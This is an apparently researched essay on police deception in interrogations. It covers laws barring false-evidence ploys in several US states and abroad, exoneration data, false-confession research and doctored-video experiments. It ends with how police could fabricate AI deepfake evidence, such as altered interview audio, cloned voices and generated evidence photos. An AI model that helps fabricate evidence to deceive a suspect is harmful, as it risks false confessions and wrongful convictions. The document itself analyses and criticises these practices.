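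Oregon and Connecticut require prosecutors to present clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than a preponderance. In Oregon, prosecutors must also show that the child did not speak in response to the false information, according to the Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in Oregon*. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Deceptive or Coercive Interrogation Tactics* (2023) describes a similar requirement. This is close to the presumption that Kentucky's judges created for forged documents, and it would be hard to satisfy if a teenager confessed minutes after watching a deepfake. Delaware's text, as Reid quotes it, is stricter still and simply makes the statement inadmissible.

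Most of the statutes apply only when the officer knows the information is false. Connecticut's also covers evidence the officer should have known was false, so it could apply to a detective who carelessly repeated an invented match from a software tool. Utah's is narrower than most because it covers only false information reasonably likely to draw an incriminating response.

California forbids the widest range of tactics. Its statute, in force since July 2024, bars threats, deception and "psychologically manipulative" techniques. The Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in California* gives examples of these techniques, including playing down the seriousness of a crime to get a particular answer and offering a choice between two incriminating explanations. Much of the Reid method's second step consists of such techniques, so a California officer who stopped lying about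 evidence but otherwise followed the method with a 16-year-old would still break the law.

Local prosecutors can go further than their legislature. Minnesota's statute makes a deceived child's statement presumptively inadmissible, but prosecutors in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, have agreed not to offer such a statement at all, according to their office's *HCAO Policy on Youth Interrogations*. They also refuse statements that follow a polygraph or a computerised voice stress test, the device that Kansas police used on Phillip Garrett. The policy also helps a child who pleads guilty without a suppression hearing, because a prosecutor can refuse to rely on the statement from the start.

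### Virginia's replica documents

In April 2021, a Virginia Beach prosecutor asked the state's Department of Forensic Science for a copy of a report that police had forged in the department's name for an interrogation. WHRO's *Virginia Beach police forged lab documents to coerce confessions* (2022) describes at least five such forgeries between March 2016 and February 2020. Police usually used them to claim that the suspect's DNA was connected to a crime.

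One of the forged reports had already been used as evidence in a bail hearing. When the prosecutor learned that it was fake, she told the judge and the defence lawyer, and the defendant received a new hearing, according to the ABA Journal's *Local police used fake DNA reports in bid to win confessions*. The Florida judges in *Cayward* had predicted this kind of accident. Virginia judges had accepted dummy reports in *Arthur* in 1997, but their decision did not require other departments to keep forgeries in a separate file.

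The police chief ordered his officers to stop using forged reports. In January 2022 the city council signed an agreement with the state attorney general that required training, as well as notice to the people police had questioned with forged reports. The city called the technique "very limited" and legal, according to iNFOnews. It may well have been legal, given the 1997 ruling.

Jackie Glass, a member of the Virginia House of Delegates, proposed the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1281* (2022), which would have banned "inauthentic replica documents" from all custodial interrogations, including those of adults. She told a local newspaper that she wanted to protect the integrity of the work of forensic scientists and police, according to The Independent News' *Glass bill would ban ruses that involve fake documents* (2022). The bill died in committee. She later proposed a version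 that covered only children, which passed narrowly in 2025, by 51 votes to 48 in the House and 22 to 18 in the Senate, according to VPAP's *HB2692* (2025). It took effect on 1 July 2025.

The Code of Virginia's section *Custodial interrogation of a child; parental notification and contact; inadmissibility of statement* is the closest thing in the United States to a ban on AI-fabricated evidence in the interview room. Officers may not knowingly make false statements about a material fact to secure a child's cooperation, confession or conviction, "including by use of inauthentic replica documents". The definition covers documents made "by any means, including artificial intelligence" that carry a false statement, signature, seal, letterhead or contact details, or that materially misrepresent a fact. The ban also applies to an officer's "agent", so police could not avoid it by asking someone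 else to make the forgery.

It is less clear that a video counts as a document. A defence lawyer would have a good argument that it doesn't have to, because the law bans false statements of any kind and replica documents are only one example. Playing a child a deepfake of his friend confessing makes a false statement about what the friend did. However, Glass's later drafting in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1261* (2026) refers to "inauthentic replica documents or computer-generated audiovisual evidence", and a prosecutor could cite the "or" to argue that the 2025 law covers only replica documents.

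Virginia police must normally put an arrested child in contact with a parent before questioning, except in certain situations, such as when they cannot find the parent or when someone's life is in imminent danger. The clause that excludes statements obtained by deceiving a child has the same exceptions. Legislators probably meant only to excuse officers from contacting the parent. Read literally, though, the clause might let prosecutors use a statement that police obtained by lying to a child whose parents they could not find.

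The 2026 bill would cover adults but restrict police less. It would direct a state agency to write a model interrogation policy, with guidance on when false promises, misleading statements about evidence, replica documents and computer-generated recordings are lawful. This implies that police may sometimes show an adult a fabricated video. Departments would have had to adopt matching policies by July 2027, but in February 2026 a House committee postponed the bill to the next session (VPAP, *HB1261*, 2026). Virginia police can therefore still show a forged report to an eighteen-year-old, subject only to the voluntariness test.

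### Attempts to protect adults

Illinois has the most developed proposal for adults. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2596* (2025) would presume a confession inadmissible if an officer knowingly deceived a suspect of any age at a police station or other place of detention. The bill covers felonies and misdemeanour sex offences. Prosecutors could rebut the presumption by a preponderance of the evidence, based on the totality of the circumstances. The House assigned the bill to a committee twice, and it went back to the Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2596* (2026). It has not become law and will lapse in January 2027, when the current legislature's term ends.

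The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6806* (2019) would have made statements inadmissible if police obtained them with false facts about evidence, and its sponsors have reintroduced it in every legislative session since. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1860* (2025), went to the Codes Committee in January 2025. Neither that bill nor a separate New York bill limited to suspects under 18 has become law. The most ambitious proposal, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.258* (2025), would have a state council write interrogation standards that limit deception and eventually eliminate it.

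Where lawmakers have extended protection beyond children, they have usually chosen another group that seems easy to mislead. Illinois's ban now applies to "protected persons". The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura advances measure against deceptive interrogation tactics* explains that the term covers minors and people with severe or profound intellectual or developmental disabilities. That threshold is high enough that it would probably have excluded Henry Reynolds, whose conviction the Kansas judges reversed in 2025. His estimated IQ was in the 60s, which psychologists would normally class as a mild disability.

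The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deceptive or Coercive Interrogation Tactics* (2023) applies its presumption to suspects of every age for some coercive tactics, including unreasonably withholding food, sleep or medication, and threatening physical force. Its express prohibition on false claims about evidence protects only young suspects.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 572 in October 2025, after the Los Angeles Times revealed that officers had drawn information from the relatives of people killed by police in order to shield the officers involved from legal consequences. The law requires police agencies to have policies that bar threats and deception in such interviews, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Governor Newsom Signs Bill to Protect Grieving Families from Police Deception*. The exceptions cover threats to public safety and relatives who are under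 arrest or directly involved in the investigation. The relatives the law protects are not suspects, so legislators had reasons other than false confessions to object to police lies.

The second California law, AB 1905, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and limits operations in which undercover agents pose as fellow prisoners to draw out a suspect. Mihalovich (2026), in *New California law restricts undercover police operations targeting youth*, reports that some of these operations included false evidence ploys and that police paid agents up to $3,000 a day. The ban protects people under 26 who were 17 or younger at the time of the alleged crime, unless authorities believe someone's life could be in danger.

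A court could act before any of these legislatures. In Minnesota, police stopped Michelle Weisen's car and asked to search her, and she refused several times. After they told her that a body scanner at the jail would find anything she was carrying, she admitted having methamphetamine and handed it over. Her appeal was pending before the state's supreme court at the end of July 2026, according to the ACLU's *State v. Weisen* (2026).

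The Minnesota court already forbids police to mislead suspects about their legal rights, and warned in 1995 that officers who use deception "proceed on thin ice". The state's defence lawyers' association (MACDL) and the ACLU of Minnesota want it to ban trickery altogether, and their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) proposes two ways to do so. The judges could interpret the state constitution more strictly than the federal one, or they could use their supervisory power over the state's courts, as they did in 1994 when they required police to record interrogations. The supervisory power would suit a rule on fabricated recordings, because the judges would not have to find that every forgery is coercive. They could also decide the case more narrowly, because the officers allegedly lied about whether Weisen could refuse a search.

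### Germany, England and Canada

Section 136a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure forbids officers to impair a suspect's freedom to decide through deception, ill-treatment, exhaustion, drugs or hypnosis. The ban applies even if the suspect consents, and a court may not use a statement obtained this way even if the suspect agrees to its use. A German judge who finds that a prohibited deception influenced a statement has no discretion to admit it, unlike an American judge applying the voluntariness test.

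German judges have kept the rule workable by reading "deception" narrowly. Officers may use what lawyers call criminalistic cunning, which includes holding back what they know, asking leading or trick questions, and leaving a suspect's mistaken belief uncorrected. They may not knowingly invent facts, so presenting a deepfake as real evidence would plainly violate the ban. In 1988 the Federal Court of Justice applied the ban to an officer who falsely claimed to have overwhelming evidence.

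The protection applies only if the violation is established, and remaining doubt about whether it happened does not help the defendant. German courts also generally allow evidence that police find by following up an inadmissible statement, so a court might exclude a confession obtained by lying but admit the weapon it led police to.

England has no general ban on deceiving suspects. Under section 76 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, once the defence raises the issue, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a confession did not result from oppression, or from anything said or done that was likely to make a confession unreliable. This applies even if the confession is true. Section 78 lets a judge exclude any prosecution evidence that would make the trial too unfair. English judges can therefore consider reliability directly, which the U.S. Supreme Court declined to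 do under the Due Process Clause in *Connelly*.

*R v Mason* (1987) shows how section 78 applies to a lie about evidence. Police suspected Mason of setting fire to a car but had little evidence against him. They falsely told him and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on glass from the bottle used to start the fire. The solicitor advised him to explain himself, and he confessed. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction and hoped "never again to hear of deceit such as this". The judges gave heavy weight to the deception of the solicitor, so *Mason* does not settle how a court would treat the same lie told only to a suspect. Section 78 also gives judges discretion, so another judge could decide differently.

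Canadian law is closer to American law. In *R v Oickle* (2000), police investigating a series of fires in Nova Scotia gave a volunteer firefighter a polygraph test, told him he had failed and exaggerated the test's reliability. He confessed to most of the fires, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored his convictions. The majority called the use of non-existent evidence dangerous because it can persuade a suspect that denial is futile. But it held that even fabricated evidence does not on its own require a court to exclude a confession. Judges weigh it alongside any threats, promises or oppressive conditions.

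Canada adds two protections. Prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a confession was voluntary. Judges can also exclude a voluntary confession if police used a trick so bad that it would "shock the community". The usual example is an officer who pretends to be a chaplain hearing a confession. It is unclear whether a deepfake of a friend or a dead victim would qualify, and public reaction to the technology might influence the answer.

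In the imagined robbery case, the partner's confession would be inadmissible in Germany and quite likely excluded in England. A Canadian judge could admit it if the rest of the interrogation was mild.

Two sets of nonbinding principles discourage deception. An international group led by Juan Méndez, a former United Nations expert on torture, published the Méndez Principles in 2021. They call on governments to replace coercive, manipulative and confession-driven questioning with interviews that build rapport, and to give suspects safeguards such as access to a lawyer. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, addressed deceptive questioning in section 11.04(d) of its policing principles (2023). American legislators and police departments can choose whether to adopt its recommendations.

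### Whether police need to lie

Police who oppose these laws argue that some guilty people confess only because they think the evidence against them is overwhelming. This is surely true, but it is harder to know how many crimes would go unsolved if officers could not lie, because the available figures are poor.

Germany bans police from deceiving suspects, and its police report clearing more than 90 percent of homicides, while American police have recently cleared between 50 and 60 percent of murders. These figures are not directly comparable. The German figure includes attempted killings, whose victims can often name the attacker, and German police count a case as cleared once they have identified a suspect, whereas American police normally have to arrest and charge someone. Shootings are also more common in the United States and harder to solve than killings within a family. The comparison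 shows that a country can ban deception and still identify most killers, but it does not show how much the ban hinders investigations.

English confession rates are slightly more useful because they allow a comparison over time. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson reviewed English studies from around the time the 1984 Act came into force and found that roughly 50 to 60 percent of suspects confessed or made admissions, with no lasting collapse afterwards. These studies mixed serious crimes with petty ones, and English police did not lie in every interview before the Act, so the averages could easily hide a modest loss of confessions in difficult cases.

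Reformers also overstate their case. The Innocence Project's *Oregon Deception Bill is Signed into Law* (2021) describes non-deceptive methods as "far more effective in producing reliable confessions", but Slobogin found no good evidence for that claim.

Clearance rates are also a flawed measure of whether deceiving suspects works. A case counts as cleared when police charge an innocent person who confessed, so a department that produced false confessions could look more successful than one that did not. A useful study would have to follow cases to their end and check how many confessions were true.

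The American laws for minors could help researchers study how a ban on lying affects confessions and clearances, because police in the same state may lie to a suspect of 18 but not to one of 17. No published research appears to have compared confessions or clearances before and after any of these laws, so it is uncertain how many a general ban on lying would prevent. Banning only fabricated evidence would probably prevent few, since Reid already tells investigators never to fabricate evidence and, as a general practice, to avoid misrepresenting "incontrovertible or dispositive evidence".

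## What is known about false confessions

The main argument for these laws is that lies about evidence make innocent people confess. Researchers have tested that claim with records of wrongful convictions and with experiments. The records come from real police interrogations, but they rarely show which tactic produced the confession. In experiments, researchers can change one tactic at a time, but the participants are usually students who risk little by signing a false confession.

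### The exoneration record

The National Registry of Exonerations, run by three American universities, collects cases since 1989 in which a court convicted someone who was later cleared. By early 2025 it held 3,651 exonerations, and in 460 of them (13 percent) the innocent person had confessed. The share was 23 percent in homicide cases, according to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), which updates a 2010 scientific review.

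Newer reports do not differ much from earlier ones. MSUToday (2025) reports that false confessions were a factor in 15 percent of the 147 exonerations that the Registry first reported for 2024. According to passages quoted in *April 14* (Levy, 2026), the Registry had added 97 exonerations from 2025 by 6 April 2026, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. The 2025 total will rise as the Registry learns of more cases.

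The percentages depend heavily on which other miscarriages of justice come to light. In 2022 the Registry recorded 99 drug exonerations from Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant had planted drugs and weapons on people. Such cases rarely need a confession, so they lower the overall share. Among DNA exonerations, which mostly concern rape and murder, the Innocence Project puts the share at nearly 30 percent, but it also counts cases in which a co-defendant's confession implicated the innocent person. A European registry that opened in 2024 has found false confessions in 37 percent of its 136 cases.

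These figures do not measure how often innocent suspects confess. The Registry counts confessions only among people who were convicted and later cleared. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many innocent people police question and how many of them confess, and nobody records either number. Kassin and colleagues point out that the Registry also leaves out suspects whom prosecutors released before trial, and that many false confessors never clear their names because they pleaded guilty to a lesser charge or cannot prove their innocence.

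Proving that a confession is false often takes luck. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven cases from 1971 to 2002 and found four kinds of proof: the crime turns out never to have happened, the confessor could not physically have committed it, police catch the real culprit, or forensic tests rule the confessor out. Without any of these, a false confession looks the same as a true one.

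A false confession may look more convincing than a true one. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has counted 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, more than 100 of them involving false confessions. The centre's director, Brandon Garrett, analysed these cases in *Confession Contamination and DNA Exonerations, 1989-2025* (2026). In nearly all of them, the confession contained details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known. Since the confessors were innocent, they presumably learned many of the details from the police. A fabricated video could contaminate a confession in the same way, because a suspect who watches it learns how the police think the crime happened.

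### Three types of false confession

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types in 1985, and most researchers still use their categories.

In a voluntary false confession, the person comes forward without police pressure. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Some voluntary confessors want attention, but many are protecting someone. In one study, 17 percent of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of them said they did it to protect someone else. Police lies about evidence play little part in these cases.

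In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but gives in, usually to end the interrogation or to get something he wants right away, such as sleep or permission to go home. Five teenagers confessed after long interrogations in the Central Park jogger case of 1989 and retracted their confessions immediately. Juries convicted them anyway, and it took 13 years to clear them. A lie about evidence can push a suspect towards this kind of confession by making denial seem futile.

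In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe, at least for a while, that he committed the crime. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother beaten to death. Police told him that a polygraph test was infallible and that he had failed it. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said, and hours later, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He eventually described cutting her throat with a razor. A jury convicted him, but the courts cleared him soon afterwards. The psychologists Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith attributed such cases to suspects losing trust in their own memory and coming to depend on what others tell them.

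These beliefs can last. Four of the six people wrongly convicted of a murder in Beatrice, Nebraska, had confessed after being told that evidence implicated them and that they had repressed their memories. DNA cleared all six about 20 years later, but two still had vivid "memories" of the killing. James Anthony Gray, the Kentucky man who saw a forged DNA report, reasoned in a similar way when he confessed, although no court found him innocent.

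A deepfake's effect on a suspect depends on what it shows. A video of an accomplice naming him may mainly convince him that he will lose at trial, while a video of him committing the crime may also make him doubt his memory.

### The interrogation of Thomas Perez

In August 2018 Thomas Perez Jr. told police in Fontana, California, that his father had gone out and not come home. Officers began to suspect him of murder and questioned him for about 17 hours. They told him they had found his father's body and that it was in the morgue. They also brought his dog into the room and said it would have to be put down. Perez, plainly in distress, eventually said he had killed his father. When the officers left him alone in the room, he tried to hang himself.

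Perez's father was alive. The city later paid Perez nearly $900,000 to settle his lawsuit. The Registry's count excludes the case because no court convicted him, although his confession was clearly false.

The lie about the body was a powerful false evidence ploy because it took away Perez's best reason to think himself innocent, which was that his father might simply have been somewhere else. But the case does not show that the lie alone would have made him confess. The threat to the dog resembled the threat in *Lynumn* to take away a suspect's children. The interrogation was also extremely long. North American detectives estimate that their interrogations last 1.6 hours on average, whereas Drizin and Leo found an average of 16.3 hours for proven false confessions where the length was known. Sleep loss, hunger and isolation build up over that time. In a laboratory study by Steven Frenda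 and colleagues, people who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession the next morning than people who had slept.

### Experiments on false evidence

Kassin and Katherine Kiechel designed the standard experiment in 1996. They asked 79 students to type characters that someone read aloud, and warned them not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The computer then crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. For half of the students, the researchers' accomplice in the room claimed to have seen them press it. The researchers also varied how fast the students had to type.

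The false witness raised the share of students who signed a confession from 48 to 94 percent. Among students who typed slowly and faced no witness, 35 percent signed. Everyone who typed fast and faced the witness signed. Of that group, 65 percent later told a stranger that they had hit the key, which suggests that they believed it.

People can easily press a key without noticing, so a student might reasonably have believed the witness. Other researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, which is harder to do by accident. Nobody confessed, with or without a false witness. False evidence seems to work best on people who are unsure of what they did, which in a real case might mean a suspect who was drunk, half asleep or in shock.

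Jennifer Perillo and Kassin tested the bluff in three experiments published in 2011. In the first two, which used the ALT key set-up with 79 and 44 students, innocent students confessed more often after hearing that the computer had recorded their keystrokes, even though nobody said what the record contained. In the third, 72 students worked on problems they were supposed to solve alone, and some helped another student. The experimenter accused all 72 of cheating. When the experimenter claimed that a hidden camera had filmed the session, 93 percent of the guilty students and 50 percent of the innocent ones signed a confession. The innocent students presumably expected the film to clear them.

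*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 experiments, most using American students. The odds of a false confession, meaning the number of people who falsely confess divided by the number who don't, were 2.98 times as high with evidence ploys as when people were simply asked whether they did it. They were 4.47 times as high with evidence ploys as in information-gathering interviews. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 1.59 to 5.59 for the first and 1.46 to 13.68 for the second.

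Among guilty participants, evidence ploys did not produce significantly more true confessions than plain questions, and they produced fewer than information-gathering interviews (odds ratio 0.37). This weakens the case for the ploys. It also partly addresses Slobogin's doubts about information-gathering interviews, although only five studies directly compared them with accusatorial questioning of guilty people, and none involved a real crime.

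The pooled figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. Catlin and colleagues warn that studies finding an effect may have been easier to publish, and that the model separating evidence ploys from other accusatorial tactics did not fit the data consistently. Several individual experiments found no effect. In one, the experimenter showed participants a written confession with another participant's forged signature, much like the trick in the imagined robbery, and it made no difference to confession rates. In another, police officers questioned 120 innocent men, some of them by focusing on the evidence, and none confessed.

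### Doctored video

The experiment closest to a police deepfake used an iMac and ordinary editing software. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (2008), Nash and Wade filmed University of Warwick students answering quiz questions on a computer and betting fake money on each answer. Students were supposed to take from a pile of money called the bank when they saw a green tick and pay money back when they saw a red cross. Before each student returned two or three hours later, the researchers replaced a green tick in the recording with a red cross, so the student appeared to take money after a wrong answer.

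The experimenter then accused the student of wrongly taking money. Half of the students were only told that a video proved it, and the other half watched the doctored clip. The experimenter asked them to sign a confession, and asked once more if they refused. Students who signed would lose their £6 payment, and those who refused would have to see the professor in charge. Afterwards each student sat in a waiting room with a friendly stranger who asked what had happened. The stranger worked for the researchers, who secretly recorded the conversation to judge whether the student believed the accusation.

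Each of the two experiments had 30 students, 15 in each group. The experimenter accused the students of taking money once in the first experiment and three times in the second, an accusation that outside volunteers rated as much less plausible.

| Outcome | One theft: told of video | One theft: saw video | Three thefts: told of video | Three thefts: saw video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the confession | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
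| Signed at the first request | 11 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Believed it at least partly | 10 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Believed it fully | 9 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

Seeing the video did not make students more likely to confess, because nearly everyone confessed after only hearing about it. Those who saw it signed somewhat sooner, but in both experiments the difference was small enough to be chance. The video did clearly make students more likely to believe they were guilty. When the accusation was implausible, 11 of the 15 students who saw the video became convinced that they had taken the money, compared with 2 of the 15 who only heard about it. One student told the stranger that they could not remember taking it, but that the video was "kind of quite clear".

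The study therefore gives little evidence that a forged video extracts more confessions than a spoken lie about one, but it does support the fear that a forged video produces more internalised confessions. That finding rests on only 60 people. Nash and Wade acknowledge that, without a group accused on no evidence, they cannot tell how much of the high confession rate came from the mention of a video and how much from the task. The students could also think of the theft as a careless mistake, which would be much harder with a crime such as a stabbing.

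False images do not always produce more confessions than false written claims. In a dissertation experiment that Catlin and colleagues include, students who read a false written claim confessed most often, while those shown a false photograph confessed no more often than those shown no evidence. That result supports the Maryland judges in *Lincoln*, who refused to assume that images have a stronger effect than words.

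Fake video can also affect witnesses, whose evidence police may use to test a confession. In an experiment that Wade, Donna Green and Nash published in 2010, 60 people did the gambling task beside someone whom the researchers later accused of cheating. The researchers asked each participant to sign a statement that they had seen the cheating, but only if they really had. Nearly 40 percent of those who had watched a doctored video signed at the first request, compared with about 10 percent of those who had only heard that a video existed and 5 percent of those who had heard of no video. Seeing the video made a large difference, unlike in the confession study.

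A better-known study, which used no fake images, suggested that false memories of crime are easy to create. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter interviewed students three times about a crime they had supposedly committed in early adolescence. They mixed in true details from the students' families and encouraged them to picture the event. They concluded that 70 percent of the students developed a false memory of committing the crime. In 2018 Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek applied stricter coding that separated remembering an event from believing it had happened, and the share with false memories fell to about 30 percent. Shaw defended the original method. The distinction matters less for interrogations than for memory science, because a suspect may confess without remembering the crime. Before Reilly claimed to remember anything, he said it looked as if he had done it. Researchers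 have also begun to ask whether an AI interviewer can plant false memories in witnesses.

### Objections from the interview room

The firm behind the Reid method denies that lies about evidence are the real cause of false confessions. In *Why do the courts reject the premise from false confession experts* (2025), the firm's Joseph Buckley argues that in every case critics cite, investigators also used threats, promises, very long interrogations or other coercion. He relies on criminologist J. Pete Blair's study of the first 110 DNA exonerations, in which every false confession Blair found by a cognitively normal person involved such tactics.

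The Perez case fits Buckley's account, and Blair's finding is a good reason to doubt that a single lie told to a calm, rested adult often produces a false confession. But the finding leaves out many of the people most at risk. Kassin and colleagues report that of 34 British wrongful convictions that rested mainly on a confession, 24 primarily involved the suspect's mental vulnerabilities. A lie can also be necessary to produce a false confession without being enough on its own. For several hours, Marty Tankleff, aged 17, denied attacking his parents. He confessed after a detective falsely told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker, and it took 18 years to clear him.

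Buckley himself advises investigators not to lie about evidence to a suspect who says he may have committed the crime but cannot remember it, to immature young people, or to suspects with diminished mental capacity. That advice makes sense only if false evidence can mislead such people. But an officer cannot always tell in advance who will start to doubt his memory. Reilly, for example, did not doubt his until after the polygraph.

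His second objection is that experiments are too unlike real interrogations. He quotes a federal judge who pointed out that the students were not real suspects and did not face a serious penalty. The innocent students in Perillo and Kassin's cheating experiment had also been told that they would not get into trouble if the camera cleared them, a promise no competent court would accept from a detective. An academic review of the field ends with a similar conclusion, reprinted in Reid's *False Confessions*, that classroom and laboratory settings "bear no resemblance to actual criminal suspects" and their questioning.

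The low stakes in these experiments surely inflate the rates of false confession. Someone who signs away £6 to avoid a professor will not necessarily accept a prison sentence on the same evidence. Researchers have raised the stakes as far as ethics committees allow, with financial penalties and accusations of academic misconduct, and still found an effect, but those penalties are far milder than prison. Real interrogations also involve far more pressure than any experiment. A student spends a few minutes with a researcher, while a suspect can face 17 hours with detectives who refuse to accept a denial. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so the laboratory percentages cannot predict how many real suspects will confess falsely. The experiments are better evidence that false evidence can increase false confessions, because researchers chose at random which students faced it.

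Kassin and colleagues also cite a survey in which 94 percent of 87 specialists considered that claim reliable enough to present in court. The survey adds less evidence than it seems to, because the specialists presumably relied on the same cases and experiments.

Observing real interrogations avoids the problem of low stakes but creates others. In a study published in 1996, Leo observed 182 interrogations in California, some in person and others on video. Suspects confessed or made admissions in 83 percent of the cases where detectives used false evidence and in 78 percent of those where they used true evidence. Defenders of deception could argue from this that lies work at least as well as facts, and critics could argue that police gain almost nothing by lying.

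The figures support neither reading. Detectives used false evidence in about 30 percent of the interrogations, roughly 55 cases, so a gap of five percentage points amounts to about three suspects. Many of the detectives who lied had also presented true evidence, so the two groups overlap. Detectives also chose when to lie, and may have done so mainly when their real evidence was weak or when they thought a suspect was close to confessing. Most importantly, Leo could not know which suspects were guilty, so a false confession counted as a success in both groups.

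### How much a confession proves

Police and judges need to know how much more likely a guilty person is to confess than an innocent one. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability that a guilty suspect confesses divided by the probability that an innocent suspect does. If the ratio is 1, guilty and innocent people confess equally often, and a confession is worthless as evidence.

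Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain questioning leads 60 percent of guilty suspects and 5 percent of innocent ones to confess. A guilty suspect is then 12 times as likely to confess as an innocent one, so a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 12. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent before confessing, the odds rise from 1:1 to 12:1, and the probability of guilt rises from 50 to about 92 percent.

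Suppose that a false evidence ploy raises the confession rates to 70 percent of guilty suspects and 20 percent of innocent ones (also invented figures). The ploy produces more true confessions, but the ratio between the rates falls to 3.5, so a confession now raises the probability of guilt only to 78 percent. The guilty were already likely to confess, so their rate could not rise much, whereas the rate among the innocent quadrupled.

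No study has measured these rates in real interrogations, but the pooled experiments give the size of the change, which can be applied to the same invented starting rates. An odds ratio of 2.98 would raise the innocent rate from 5 to about 14 percent. The table leaves the guilty rate for evidence ploys at 60 percent because the pooled experiments showed no significant change from plain questioning. It also includes the rates Perillo and Kassin measured for the bluff.

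| Method | Guilty who confess | Innocent who confess | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questioning (invented rates) | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| Evidence ploy (invented rates) | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Evidence ploy (invented starting rates, measured change) | 60% | 14% | 4.4 | 82% |
| Information-gathering interview (invented starting rates, measured change) | 79% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
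| Bluff (rates measured among students) | 93% | 50% | 1.9 | 65% |

The ploy does the most damage when police had little reason to suspect the person. In the invented example, if the probability of guilt was only 20 percent before the interrogation, a confession to plain questions raises it to 75 percent, while a confession after the ploy raises it to only 47 percent. Detectives with strong real evidence have less need to invent any, so lying is probably most tempting in weak cases like the one against Paul Cayward in Florida.

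Jurors who don't know about the ploy, or don't understand its effect, will give the confession as much weight as one obtained without it. They may also be persuaded by details that the suspect learned from the police, even though those details don't make the confession any more likely to be true.

The case for ploys is stronger if most people whom police interrogate are guilty. If 90 of every 100 suspects were guilty, the invented ploy would produce nine extra true confessions and between one and two extra false ones, which some people would accept for serious crimes. But this calculation depends on ploys making more guilty people confess, and the pooled experiments did not find a reliable increase. It also leaves out the harm done when a false confession lets the real offender stay free. Researchers who studied DNA exonerations identified 109 actual perpetrators who had escaped arrest while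 someone else was convicted, and 102 of them later committed 337 more offences, including 43 homicides.

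## Showing a suspect AI-generated evidence

Logan imagines two robbery suspects. An officer falsely tells the first that his partner has named him, while the second watches a deepfake in which the first names him. The first suspect can doubt either the officer or his partner. If the second takes the video as real, he can no longer suspect the officer, and is left wondering why his friend would name him and whether a jury would believe the accusation.

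### How police would make and use a deepfake

To imitate someone, police would need pictures or recordings of that person, and they usually have some already, such as a booking photograph, body-camera footage or an interview video. In *Designed Deceit*, Healy imagines officers filming a real interview with one murder suspect, then changing the sound so that he seems to say that his accomplice "planned the entire operation and actually pulled the trigger". They alter his lips to match and play the video to the accomplice, who has little reason to doubt it because the room, clothes and face are real.

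Imitating a voice may take less material. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Voice Engine could do it from a 15-second sample. In another of Healy's examples, officers record a small boy saying how much "daddy loved mommy" and use it to make a recording of him screaming that "daddy kept hitting mommy", which they play to his father.

Officers could also generate a scene from nothing. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, made fake evidence photographs by asking an AI model to describe a real photograph in detail, for example of a damaged car. They then gave the description to image generators, which produced new images of similar damage. The descriptions included bad lighting and cluttered backgrounds, because genuine evidence photographs have those flaws. A detective could similarly ask for the look of a cheap security camera, and Logan cites research showing that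 low resolution makes fakes harder to recognise.

The officer decides when the suspect sees the clip, how often, and on what screen. The officer can wait until the suspect has committed to an account that the clip contradicts. An officer using the Reid method would also cut off denials, so the suspect might have little chance to point out what looks wrong in the clip.

The suspect's conclusion depends on what the fabricated evidence shows. The partner may decide to tell his side before his friend does more damage. Healy describes another suspect, who says he passed out drunk before the victim died. Police show him a fabricated video of himself breaking a bottle in a bar and cutting the victim's throat, and he remembers nothing that would contradict it. Logan mentions that police could also tell a suspect she blacked out and show her a deepfake of her own confession. She might then think she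 has already confessed and has little to lose by confessing again.

The deepfake file remains after the interview. If a camera records the interrogation, it also records the deepfake on the screen, without a label. Tan and colleagues recommend provenance records, which are tamper-evident logs of where a file came from and how it changed, but filming the screen would not copy the log. Prosecutors may not knowingly present false evidence at trial as genuine, but they may want to play the clip openly as a fake to explain the confession, as New Jersey prosecutors did with the staged tape in *Patton*. The deepfake could also endanger the man it imitates, because the suspect may tell other prisoners that the man informed on him.

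### No reported case so far

In 2025, Logan found no case of police using a deepfake in an interrogation, and none appears to have come to light in any country since, at least in English-language reporting. *Police And AI* (Brickey, 2026), a student article in the *Brooklyn Law Review*, also found "no public reports" of police using AI for deceptive interrogation.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that police have never shown a suspect AI-generated evidence, since a suspect who believes a fake video and pleads guilty has no reason to complain about it. The forged laboratory reports in Virginia Beach also were not exposed for years.

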